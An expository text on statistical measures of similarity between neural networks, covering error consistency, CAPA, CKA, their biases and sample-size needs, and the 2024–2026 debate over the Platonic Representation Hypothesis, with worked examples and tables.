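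Low agreement also reveals errors without any labels. Suppose two classifiers, each 99% accurate on their original test, agree on only 70% of images from a new source. At least one classifier is wrong on every image where they disagree, so their error rates on the new images add up to at least 30%. At least one of them must therefore be wrong on 15% or more of those images.

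## Measures that compare errors instead of answers

If accurate networks agree mostly because both are right, they can be compared where they are wrong instead. Geirhos and colleagues argue that the items two accurate systems both get right provide little evidence about whether their strategies differ, so the few errors are the most informative part of a test. Several measures based on this idea are meant to separate how often two networks fail together from how often each fails, and some also consider which wrong answers the networks give.

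Suppose two language models answer the same 1,000 four-option questions and each gets 900 right. A second pair has the same accuracies but independent errors.

| Number of questions | Pair with shared errors | Pair with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 860 | 810 |
| Only the first model right | 40 | 90 |
| Only the second model right | 40 | 90 |
| Both wrong | 60 | 10 |
| Both wrong, with the same wrong answer | 45 | about 3 |

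The models in the first pair give the same answer on 860 + 45 questions, so their output agreement is 0.905. Their agreement in correctness is 0.92. For the second pair, the figures are about 0.813 and 0.82. The first pair fails together six times as often as the second, but its raw agreement is only nine or ten percentage points higher.

### Error consistency

Geirhos and colleagues proposed *error consistency* to remove the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

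error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Here "observed" is the agreement in correctness, and "expected" is its value under independent errors, p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The numerator is the excess agreement, and the denominator is what the excess would be if the models agreed on every item. For both pairs, expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. Error consistency is therefore 0.10/0.18, or 0.56, for the first pair and 0 for the second.

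The formula is the same as Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960 for agreement between human raters. Kappa removes the effect of accuracy only when it compares right and wrong results. Researchers usually apply it to the answers themselves and calculate the expected agreement from how often each rater chooses each option. If the correct answers and the models' answers are both spread evenly over the four options, that expected agreement is 0.25, however accurate the models are. The first pair would then score 0.87, and the pair with independent errors would score 0.75. Goel and colleagues therefore list ordinary kappa among the measures that do not adjust for accuracy.

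Error consistency is closely related to Pearson correlation. If each right answer is scored 1 and each wrong answer 0, the error consistency of two equally accurate models equals the Pearson correlation between their scores. Correlating errors avoids the bias that comes from correlating outputs.

The improvement is clearest for very accurate classifiers. At 99% accuracy, a pair with no mistakes in common scores −0.01 and a pair with identical mistakes scores 1, although the two pairs' raw agreement rates differ by only two percentage points. But the lowest possible score moves closer to zero as accuracy rises. For two models of equal accuracy p, it is −(1 − p)/p, which is −1 at 50% accuracy but only −0.11 at 90%. For accurate models, error consistency therefore distinguishes shared errors from independent ones much better than it distinguishes independent errors from errors that never coincide.

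Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give the score a concrete interpretation. Imagine that one of two equally accurate models copies the other's result, right or wrong, on a random share c of the items. On the rest it is right or wrong independently, at the same accuracy. The two match on all the copied items and, by chance, on some of the others, so

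observed = c + (1 − c) × expected.

Substituting this into the formula for error consistency gives exactly c, so the first pair's results look as though one model had copied 56% of them from the other. Real models could also get this score without copying, through a shared misconception or a set of unusually hard questions.

### Taking account of the wrong answers

Error consistency treats any two wrong answers as a match. If the models in the first pair had given different wrong answers on all 60 of their shared failures, their score would still be 0.56. This is a serious omission for someone who uses one model to check another, because comparing the models' answers would reveal all 60 failures.

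*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* uses a measure that looks only at shared failures:

agreement when both are wrong = (items with the same wrong answer) / (items that both get wrong).

For the first pair this is 45/60, or 0.75. On four-option questions, models that chose evenly among the wrong options would match a third of the time. This chance level falls as the number of options rises. It was 0.127 in one of the paper's two collections of test questions, where most questions had ten options and others had as few as three. The calculation leaves out every question that either model gets right, so shared correct answers don't raise the score.

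The measure ignores how often the models fail together. A pair with only ten shared failures scores 1 if the two wrong answers match every time. Comparing that pair's answers would miss only ten errors, compared with 45 for the first pair. A pair that never fails together has no score. On questions with two options, every pair that fails together scores 1. Multiplying the score by the share of questions that both models get wrong gives the share of all questions on which a comparison would miss an error. For the first pair, this is 0.75 × 0.06, or 4.5%.

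Goel and colleagues designed CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement) to combine both kinds of information. In its simplest form it uses only the models' chosen answers, called hard answers. The formula is the same as for error consistency, but "observed" is now output agreement, and "expected" is

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1),

where k is the number of options. This is the output agreement of two models with independent errors that choose evenly among the wrong options. For the first pair it is 0.8133, so CAPA is (0.905 − 0.8133)/(1 − 0.8133), or 0.49.

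The cases below vary the number of shared failures and the number of matching wrong answers separately to show how the measures differ. In every case, both models are right on 900 of the 1,000 questions.

| Shared failures, and how many have the same wrong answer | Error consistency | Agreement when both are wrong | CAPA with hard answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, of which 45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
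| 60, of which none | 0.56 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10, of which about 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 10, of which all 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.04 |

CAPA is the only one of the three that changes in both directions. It is still 0.25 when the models never give the same wrong answer, because models that fail on the same questions are also right on the same questions more often than independent models would be. But different situations can produce the same score. A pair with 30 shared failures and the same wrong answer on all 30 would also have a CAPA of 0.25. Comparing answers would miss 30 errors for that pair and none for the pair in the second row. Measuring undetected errors therefore requires separate figures for how often the models fail together and how often they give the same wrong answer.

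### CAPA with probabilities

The full version of CAPA replaces the chosen answers with the probabilities that each model assigns to the options. Its three parts are

observed = average over items of Σᵢ p₁(i)p₂(i),

expected = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average over items of 1/(k − 1),

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

In the first line, p₁(i) and p₂(i) are the probabilities that the two models give to option i. The sum is the chance that their answers would match if each model sampled its answer from its own probabilities. In the second line, p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. For a model whose confidence matches how often it is right, this average is close to its accuracy. Only the expected part requires the correct answers. With hard answers and two options per question, CAPA equals error consistency.

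Using probabilities instead of labels makes the scores differ less sharply. For the nearly identical models with opposite labels (0.49 and 0.51 against 0.51 and 0.49), the sum is 0.4998 instead of 0. For the models with the same label but very different confidence (0.99 and 0.01 against 0.51 and 0.49), it is 0.5098 instead of 1. The nearly identical models still score slightly lower than the models that differ in confidence.

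This happens because the calculation treats the two answers as separate random draws, and two uncertain models will often draw different answers even if their probabilities are equal. In an extreme case, a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.9 on every question and splits the rest evenly among three wrong options. Its observed and expected agreement with an exact copy of itself are both 0.8133, so its CAPA is 0.

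CAPA with probabilities measures whether models put their probability on the same options, item by item, more than their average confidence in the correct answer would predict. It does not measure how close two sets of probabilities are, though the difference is small for models that are nearly certain of every answer. Goel and colleagues report that their main results show the same trends under other measures, with more noise, so those results do not depend on this feature of CAPA.

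### Errors in numerical predictions

For networks that output numbers, the equivalent step is to subtract the true value from each prediction and correlate what remains, called the residuals. In the house-price example, with predictions a and b and true price t,

correlation of residuals = correlation of (a − t) and (b − t) = r,

where r is the correlation between the two networks' errors. The spread of the true prices no longer matters, so two networks with uncorrelated errors score 0 on varied and similar houses alike.

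The calculation depends on knowing the true values. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* applies it to 20 language models that rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, using human ratings as the true values, though it acknowledges that such ratings are subjective. An error in a human rating shifts every model's residual by the same amount, so the residuals correlate even when the models' own errors do not. If all these errors are unrelated, the correlation of residuals is H/(E + H), where E is the variance of each model's errors and H is the variance of the human errors. The correlation would be 0.5 if the human ratings were as noisy as the models'.

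Residuals can also correlate because imperfect networks tend to predict values too close to the average. Errors shared for this reason give little evidence about whether the networks work alike.

### Perfect and unequal models

Geirhos and colleagues write that kappa, the measure of error consistency, "corrects for accuracy but is not independent from it". In their simulations of pairs with independent errors, kappa did not correlate with the agreement expected from the pairs' accuracies. For pairs whose errors coincide, accuracy still affects which kappa values are possible.

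Klein and colleagues describe what happens to error consistency when one or both models are perfect. If both are perfect, observed and expected agreement are both 1, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. If only one is perfect, observed and expected agreement both equal the other model's accuracy, so error consistency is 0 whether that model is right 60% of the time or 99%. The zero makes sense, since a perfect model has no errors to share, but it does not mean the two models behave differently.

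Error consistency must also be low when both models make mistakes but one makes many more. Models with accuracies of 99% and 80% can agree in correctness on at most 81% of inputs, and they would be expected to agree on 79.4% if their errors were independent. Their error consistency is therefore at most about 0.08, even if the weaker model makes every mistake that the stronger one makes.

This cap affects published comparisons. In the experiment by Geirhos and colleagues on images with conflicting shapes and textures, ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, had an average error consistency of 0.068 with people, while people averaged 0.331 with each other. Geirhos and colleagues read such low scores as a sign that networks and people use very different strategies. But ResNet-50 named the correct shape on only 18% of the images, while the ten people did so on between 62% and 86%. Given these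 accuracies, its average error consistency with them could not have exceeded about 0.12, so the actual figure was more than half of the maximum. The gap in accuracy is good evidence of a different strategy, since the network relied mostly on texture. The low error consistency adds less evidence than comparing 0.068 with 0.331 would suggest.

The copying model of Klein and colleagues can also describe unequal pairs. If a model with accuracy p₂ copies a share c of its results from a model with accuracy p₁, then

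error consistency = c × 2p₁(1 − p₁) / [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)].

When two classifiers differ in accuracy, their error consistency depends on that difference as well as on copying, and the same score implies different amounts of copying depending on which model is assumed to have copied. For example, if two classifiers have accuracies of 90% and 70%, and the weaker one is wrong on everything the stronger one gets wrong, their error consistency is 0.41. This corresponds to copying 78% of the results if the weaker classifier copied from the stronger, but only 33% if the stronger copied from the weaker.

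When p₁ is 0.5, the fraction equals 1 and the score is c, whatever the other model's accuracy. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend comparing several networks with people on images that the people get right about half the time. Otherwise a network may appear less human only because it is more accurate.

Another way to deal with the cap is to measure where a pair falls between the lowest and highest disagreement that its error rates allow. Let d be the share of items on which the models give different answers, and let e₁ and e₂ be their error rates. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues defines

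min-max normalised disagreement = (d − d_min) / (d_max − d_min),

where d_min is |e₁ − e₂| and d_max is e₁ + e₂, or 1 if that sum is greater than 1. A score of 0 means that the models are as similar as their accuracies permit, and 1 means that they are as different. A pair with accuracies of 99% and 80% scores 0 if the weaker model repeats every wrong answer of the stronger one, so the measure recognises a similarity that error consistency nearly hides.

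In the worked example, the pair with shared errors disagrees on 9.5% of the questions, out of a possible range from 0 to 20%, so its min-max normalised disagreement is 0.475. The pair with independent errors scores 0.93. Both ends of the scale are fixed, but the score for independent errors varies with accuracy, which is a weakness. With four options, two equally accurate models with independent errors score 0.67 at 50% accuracy, 0.93 at 90% and 0.99 at 99%. A score of 0.9 would therefore mean fewer matches than expected by chance at 50% accuracy and more at 99%. Error consistency always scores independent errors as zero, but its maximum varies.

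### How many errors a reliable score needs

All these measures are estimates from a sample of items, but researchers have often reported error consistency without saying how uncertain it is. Klein and colleagues propose bootstrapping a confidence interval. This involves drawing a new sample of the same size from the tested items, allowing repeats and keeping both models' results on each item together, then recalculating the error consistency. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated values form the interval.

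Researchers can use the copying model for the same purpose before running an experiment. They choose two accuracies and a true error consistency, simulate many sets of results and see how widely the measured scores vary. Klein and colleagues did this for pairs of equal accuracy with a true error consistency of 0.5. Even with 400 items, the intervals were about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the difference between people and machines in an earlier well-known comparison. The intervals were wider for very accurate and very inaccurate pairs.

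The precision of error consistency depends on the number of mistakes as well as the number of items. On a test of 1,000 items, two models with 99% accuracy make about ten mistakes each. Their error consistency is 0.49 if they share five of these mistakes and 0.60 if they share six. For two models with 90% accuracy, one more shared mistake raises the score by only about 0.01. The usual large-sample approximation for kappa gives the following margins when the true error consistency is 0.5.

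| Accuracy of both models | Expected shared mistakes in 1,000 items | 95% margin with 1,000 items | Items needed for a margin of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 375 | ±0.05 | about 1,200 |
| 75% | 156 | ±0.06 | about 1,500 |
| 90% | 55 | ±0.09 | about 3,200 |
| 99% | 5 | ±0.27 | about 29,000 |

Error consistency is therefore least precise at high accuracy, where correcting for chance agreement matters most. At 50% accuracy, raw agreement in correctness already separates similar pairs of models from dissimilar ones. At 99% it barely separates them, but measuring error consistency as precisely as at 50% takes about 25 times as many items. Agreement when both models are wrong is even less precise, because it uses only the items that both get wrong. If there are five such items, each one changes the score by 0.2.

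Klein and colleagues found that bootstrapped error consistency scores for highly accurate pairs of models tend to fall below the true value when there are few test items. This happens because some of the resampled tests contain no mistakes by one of the models, which makes error consistency 0 regardless of how the other model answers.

Klein and colleagues used their method to re-examine Model-VS-Human, a benchmark that compares 52 image classifiers with people on distorted photographs. Each condition had between 160 and 640 images, and usually four to six people took part in each experiment. The new analysis supported the main finding that people are more consistent with one another than the classifiers are with people. Part of that gap may come from the cap on error consistency, because people's accuracies are closer to one another than to the classifiers'. The broad ranking of the classifiers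 was fairly stable, but small differences within it were not reliable, since every classifier's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours. The rankings from 10,000 resampled data sets had an average Kendall's tau of 0.88 with the original, meaning two randomly chosen classifiers kept their order about 94% of the time.

Klein and colleagues found a similar problem in Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how closely they resemble the brain, based partly on error consistency with people. The benchmark does not store each network's individual responses, so they simulated them with the copying model, using plausible values for the unknown accuracies. One network ranked first, but any of the others in the top ten could have been second.

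As a rule of thumb, they recommend at least 1,000 items per classifier, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%. Error consistency equals the copying share at a lower accuracy, 50%, but they note that accuracies near 75% are standard in experiments with people, partly because participants lose motivation when a task is too hard. Networks that are right 99% of the time on ordinary inputs would need harder ones to meet the accuracy recommendation, and they may fail differently on those.

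The choice of inputs can greatly change how similar two models appear. *Rashomon Alignment* (Santos, van der Putten and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two classifiers that are each 94% accurate on a test set, so they must both be right or both be wrong on at least 88% of the test items. On points spread evenly over the whole range of possible inputs, they give the same answer only 45% of the time. Error-based measures could not detect this difference unless someone labelled those points.

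## The case for comparing internal representations

Two classifiers that are nearly always right make few errors to compare. Researchers can compare their representations on every test photograph, including those that both networks classify correctly. For example, both networks may label a picture "cat", but one may represent it much as it represents foxes, and the other much as it represents cushions. On one view, trained networks are similar to the extent that they encode inputs similarly, and their outputs reveal little of that encoding.

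Representations can also be compared when networks have different output categories. A network trained on CIFAR-10 and one trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred categories, choose from different labels, so counting matching labels would mean little. Kornblith and colleagues compared their hidden layers instead and found that the early ones were similar. They also compared layers within a single network to find redundant ones, which its outputs could not have identified. When they made a network deeper by repeating its layers eight times, more than half of the layers had nearly the same representation as the last one. Simple classifiers trained on each layer's activations confirmed this, since their accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

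### Calculating CKA

Suppose a test has four items and the layers being compared have two neurons each. The table gives the activations of both neurons for each item.

| Item | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 3 |
| 2 | 1, −1 | 1, −3 |
| 3 | −1, 1 | −1, 3 |
| 4 | −1, −1 | −1, −3 |

Network A has two uncorrelated neurons of equal size. Network B has the same neurons, except that the second is three times as large.

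The first step in calculating CKA is to centre each neuron by subtracting its average over the items, which here is already zero. The second is to measure how similar each network makes every pair of items, by multiplying their activations neuron by neuron and adding the products. In network A, item 1 has a similarity of 2 with itself, 0 with items 2 and 3, and −2 with item 4. In network B, the figures are 10, −8, 8 and −10. Repeating this for every item gives each network a table of 16 similarities. Writing K for network A's table and L for network B's,

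CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where the sums run over all pairs of items. In the example this is 160/√(32 × 1,312), or 0.78.

Centring makes the similarities in each table average zero, so this formula is the Pearson correlation between the two tables. CKA is therefore also a correlation, but it correlates the similarities between items rather than the networks' outputs. This version is linear CKA. Other versions measure the similarity of two items differently, but Kornblith and colleagues found that they gave much the same results, and most later work uses the linear version.

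Reordering a layer's neurons doesn't change CKA, because the products add up to the same total in any order. Rotating all the activations together doesn't change it either, and multiplying them all by the same number cancels out of the formula. Stretching a single direction does change it, as in the example, where the activations for items 1 and 3 are unrelated in network A but much alike in network B.

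An older method, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), is also unaffected by stretching. It finds the weighted sum of A's neurons and the weighted sum of B's neurons that correlate most strongly across the items. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations or their squares. In the example, A's first neuron correlates perfectly with B's first, and A's second with B's second, so the score is 1.

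The two methods differ in how much weight they give each direction. Let λᵢ be the variance of A's activations along its i-th principal direction, μⱼ the same for B, and cᵢⱼ the correlation between the items' positions along those two directions. Kornblith and colleagues showed that

CKA = Σ λᵢμⱼcᵢⱼ² / √(Σ λᵢ² · Σ μⱼ²).

In the example, the variances are in the ratio 1 to 1 for A and 1 to 9 for B, which gives 10/√(2 × 82), again 0.78. CCA gives every direction equal weight, no matter how little the activations vary along it.

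A good argument for CCA is that if the next layer of network B divides its weights for the second neuron by three, B computes exactly what A computes, so it seems wrong to call them different. Kornblith and colleagues had two replies. First, a measure that ignores every reversible linear change, as CCA does, becomes useless when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are items. Some linear change will then turn almost any arrangement of the items into any other, so the measure gives all such layers the same score. Layers this wide are common in image networks. Second, training is sensitive to scale. Networks tend to learn first along the directions in which activations vary most, and these directions are similar in networks trained from different seeds. CCA would ignore this similarity.

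### Matching layers across random seeds

In 2019 Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on a task with a presumed right answer. They trained ten networks with the same ten-layer design on CIFAR-10, each starting from different initial weights. For each layer in one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another and counted the match as correct if the two layers had the same position. They left out the output layer.

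| Measure | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression of one layer on the other | 45.4% |
| CCA and its variants | 1.4% to 15.1% |

CCA did about as well as guessing, which would succeed roughly one time in ten. This result helped make CKA the standard measure, but the gap between the two depends on the type of network. When Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on transformers, the design behind most language models, every measure did better than chance, and one form of CCA was among the best.

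The test also has limited value for judging whether two networks are alike. It shows that CKA can distinguish the third layer of a design from the fourth, which only requires the correct pair to score higher than the others. It doesn't show what a score of 0.8 means, or whether a pair that scores 0.8 on one set of images is more alike than a pair that scores 0.7 on another.

### The accuracy problem at the output layer

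CKA calculated on final outputs has the same bias as output agreement. Suppose two perfect classifiers produce one-hot outputs, with 1 for the chosen category and 0 for all others. Their outputs are then identical, so their CKA is 1 however much their hidden layers differ.

Two nearly perfect classifiers have a CKA close to 1 even if they share no mistakes. If each network chooses every category equally often and their disagreements are spread evenly over the possible pairs of answers, CKA equals the square of ordinary Cohen's kappa on the answers, which doesn't correct for accuracy. With ten categories, two classifiers that are each 99% accurate and share no mistakes have a CKA of 0.96. Two that are each 90% accurate, share 80% of their mistakes and give the same wrong answers on them have a lower CKA, 0.91.

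CKA is in one respect even less suitable than kappa for comparing outputs, because reordering one network's output categories doesn't change it. A classifier that always chooses the category listed after the correct one is always wrong, but its CKA with a perfect classifier is 1.

The problem may extend to the layers just before the output. Kornblith and colleagues found that, in the last hidden layer, their CIFAR-10 networks trained from different seeds shared only about ten dimensions, the same as the number of categories. Much of what they shared probably came from separating the ten categories, which any accurate classifier has to do. The advantage of comparing representations rather than outputs is therefore clearest in earlier layers, but CKA has other problems there.

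### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Even untrained networks can have similar representations. Two nearly identical photographs will produce similar activations in the first layer of almost any network, and two very different ones usually won't. Some of the similarity between two networks' representations therefore comes from the photographs, much as two accurate classifiers agree because both give the correct answers.

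In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022), Cui, Kumar and colleagues demonstrated the effect with the image classifier ResNet-18. They made two random networks by adding large random numbers to all the weights of a trained one. On 20 images, the first layers of the random networks had a CKA of 0.99. A network trained on ImageNet and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.95, although these two should have had far more in common.

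Their correction starts by calculating a third table of similarities, K⁰, directly from the pixels. It then subtracts as much of K⁰ from each network's table as a linear regression can account for:

corrected K = K − αK⁰,

with α chosen to make the remaining entries as small as possible. After an adjustment that turns the remainder back into a valid table of similarities, the last step is to calculate CKA as before. The random networks now scored 0.43 and the trained ones 0.72, so the order was right, though 0.43 is still a lot for networks with random weights.

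In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared an ImageNet network with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each of eight blocks of layers, they counted how many of these pairs scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. In the third and fourth blocks, ordinary CKA identified none of the trained pairs and the corrected version identified all of them. The corrected version's advantage was smaller when the random networks were made by shuffling a trained network's weights, because ordinary CKA then also succeeded in the third block. From the fifth block on, neither version identified more than a few pairs. Cui and colleagues suggest that the later layers really do differ because the two datasets have different categories.

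Whether to subtract the similarity of the inputs depends on the question. A researcher may want to count it as similarity when two networks both keep similar photographs close together, but this is poor evidence of anything they learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones, and concludes that training makes their representations less alike. It attributes the higher figure to the models' shared design, but similarity among the input texts could produce the same pattern.

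### Changes that leave the function alone

CKA is sensitive to stretching, so networks that compute the same function can get low scores. Suppose 100 neurons in one network's layer carry a signal u and one neuron carries an uncorrelated signal v of the same size, while in another network one neuron carries u and 100 carry v. The next layer can recover both signals in either network and compute the same thing. The pair's CCA score is 1, but its CKA score is 200/10,001, or about 0.02. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) contains a general proof that CKA can approach zero for pairs of networks that compute the same function.

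Moving some of the items has a similar effect. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, took one set of activations, made a copy, and shifted a group of items in the copy by the same distance in the same direction. If the next layer's weights ignore that direction, the shift has no effect on the network's answers. But as the distance grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

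ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/s × √D.

Here ρ is the share of items in the smaller of the shifted and unshifted groups, ‖m‖² is the squared length of that group's average activations, and s is the average squared length over all items. D is the effective dimension, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal directions. It measures how many directions the activations spread over, and equals 10 if the variance is divided equally among ten directions. If a single item out of 10,000 is shifted, ρ/(1 − ρ) is about 0.0001, so one outlier can bring CKA close to zero.

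Davari and colleagues took a network trained on CIFAR-10 and shifted one category's activations in the last hidden layer without moving any item across the boundaries between categories. CKA fell to almost zero, although a single linear classifier could still sort both the original and the shifted activations with more than 90% accuracy. Shifting the activations of one image out of 10,000 also lowered CKA drastically, but only when the shift was large.

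Davari and colleagues could also raise or lower the CKA score at will. Researchers often display the CKA between every two layers of a network as a grid of colours and draw conclusions about the network's structure from the pattern. They retrained a network to keep its outputs while changing this pattern. They made all its layers look alike, and in other versions made the grid resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot. Accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%, compared with 85.9% originally.

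Most networks aren't trained to manipulate CKA scores, and Davari and colleagues say that some of these changes may be rare in practice. But outliers do occur naturally. They cite earlier work on very wide and deep networks, in which a few dominant images accounted for a block of similar layers in the grid. They advise plotting the activations and using several measures together, including orthogonal Procrustes, which rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and reports the remaining distance. Procrustes is easier to interpret than CKA, but it also uses the distances between all the items, so a large enough shift will affect it too.

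### Too few items

The third problem arises when a layer has many more neurons than the test has items. Even random activations then give each item a high similarity with itself and almost none with the others. The tables from two unrelated networks will therefore correlate strongly, because both have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere.

The size of the effect has an exact formula. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, consider what happens when the items of one network are shuffled, so that each item is compared with a random other one. The average CKA over all possible shuffles is

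√(D₁D₂) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of items and D₁ and D₂ are the effective dimensions of the two layers. If both are 100, unrelated layers score about 0.10 on 1,024 items and 0.79 on 128. Small samples may also have raised the scores in the 20-image example from Cui and colleagues.

The usual remedy is debiased CKA, the subject of *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024). It leaves out each item's similarity with itself and adjusts the remaining terms. Its average over random shuffles of the items is exactly zero regardless of the effective dimensions, so wide and narrow layers have the same baseline. It does not correct for similarity inherited from the inputs, because shuffling destroys that similarity too and the baseline therefore excludes it.

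### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

These baselines matter most in the debate about whether better networks become more alike. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on the same representation, a statistical model of the world that produced the data. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what people perceive.

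"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect networks' representations to converge. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Second, larger networks can represent more functions, so they are more likely to be able to reach the best one, while smaller networks are limited to different approximations. Third, deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and larger ones do so more strongly, which further narrows the range of likely representations. If this is right, accurate networks produce similar outputs partly because they represent data in similar ways.

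Huh and colleagues mainly used a measure called mutual nearest neighbours. For each item, it lists the k items with the most similar activations in each network, then calculates the proportion that appear in both lists. With k = 10, two lists that share three items score 0.3. The researchers compared 78 vision models this way and found that those that did well on a range of visual tasks were more alike than those that did badly.

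The same measure can compare a vision model with a language model, even though they have no outputs in common. Huh and colleagues gave vision models a set of images from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions, then checked whether images that were neighbours in a vision model had captions that were neighbours in a language model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. With CKA, however, Huh and colleagues reported only "a very weak trend", as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out.

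### The 2026 recalibration

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argued that part of the trend came from model size. Larger models have wider layers, which raises the chance level of CKA. They also have more layers, and Huh and colleagues had compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the highest score. With more pairs of layers to compare, the highest score tends to be higher by chance. In simulations with unrelated random data, the highest CKA was greater for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

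Their correction is a permutation test. It shuffles the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, using the same shuffle for every layer, and again records the highest score over all pairs of layers. After many shuffles, it takes a threshold τ that chance scores exceed only about 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

(observed − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the observed score is below τ. This has the same form as error consistency, with a high chance score in place of the expected one. An observed CKA of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125.

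Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using 1,024 captioned images. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language model's ability.

| Measure | Correlation with ability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

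The trend in mutual nearest neighbours survived calibration because the measure's chance level, k/(n − 1), doesn't depend on the width of the layers. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models come to agree on which items are near each other, but not on the overall arrangement. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The evidence that the overall arrangement converges is much weaker after calibration, though a correlation of 0.45 remains.

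### Structure, distance and scale

In September 2026, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that this comparison had changed two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and depends only on which items are related, while CKA is global and depends on the sizes of the similarities. To separate the two, the paper added a global measure that ignores distance. For each model, it builds a minimum spanning tree, the network of links with the smallest total length that joins every item. The score is the share of links that the two trees have in common.

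After calibration, this score also rose with model size. You and colleagues then required the lengths of the shared links or neighbour distances to match as well. Under a moderate requirement, where a difference of about 10% cut a link's weight to 37%, the local measure kept 39% of its original value and the global one 35%. A stricter requirement necessarily lowers both scores, but it also flattened their trend with model size. They concluded that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

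A month later, Shi and colleagues raised a problem with the global part of that conclusion. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links shared by the vision and language trees. The new measure was therefore mostly counting nearest neighbours again. The trees shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the number of these links increased with model size.

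They also questioned whether the trend in CKA had disappeared. Shi and colleagues measured this trend as the rank correlation between a language model's size and its highest CKA with a vision model, averaged over vision models. The chance level of CKA varies from layer to layer, and the threshold for the highest score follows the pair of layers with the highest chance level. That pair may not be the one with the highest actual score, so calibration can subtract too much from larger models.

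| Family of language models | Trend before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

With debiased CKA, calibration changed the trend by no more than 0.06 in any family. The trend in calibrated CKA also kept its direction when Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair. The apparent disappearance of global convergence may therefore come from the calibration, though these figures don't establish that convergence, since two of the families had only three model sizes each.

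Such choices also affect neighbour overlap. Huh and colleagues had capped extreme activations before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues left out this step and compared the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models with the vision models, the trends reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mutual nearest neighbours.

The surviving trend may reflect only coarse agreement. With 1,024 varied images, an item's ten nearest neighbours may only be pictures of the same broad kind. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the number of images to 15 million, which made much closer neighbours available. The overlap between a vision model's nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The vision model's neighbours might now be cars in the same pose, while the language model's might be captions about the same make of car.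 When the number of neighbours was increased in proportion to the number of images, the overlap stayed stable, which supports coarse agreement. Koepke and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

Koepke and colleagues also found that the trend levelled off for recent language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that the trend continues if the captions are clean and informative enough. But vision and language models were still much less similar to each other than to models of their own kind.

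*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares how representations affect outputs. For each word, the method finds the direction of change in a chosen layer's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. These directions mostly matched between vision and language models after a single rotation, which CKA would ignore. The researchers also took a word's direction from a language model, rotated it, and added it to the activations for part of an image in a model that handles both images and text. That model then named a different object in that part of the image.

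## Evidence that shared errors follow shared training

If shared errors indicate shared structure, networks that have more in common should make more of the same errors. Researchers can test this by comparing networks whose architecture, training data or ancestry they know. The early evidence comes mostly from image classifiers, which researchers compared with one another and with people.

### Image classifiers and people

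Geirhos and colleagues (2020) compared people with 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. These networks, then the standard design, scan an image with small filters. Ten people and all 16 networks sorted the same silhouettes, line drawings and images with conflicting shapes and textures into 16 categories, such as "car" and "chair". The people saw each image for a fifth of a second.

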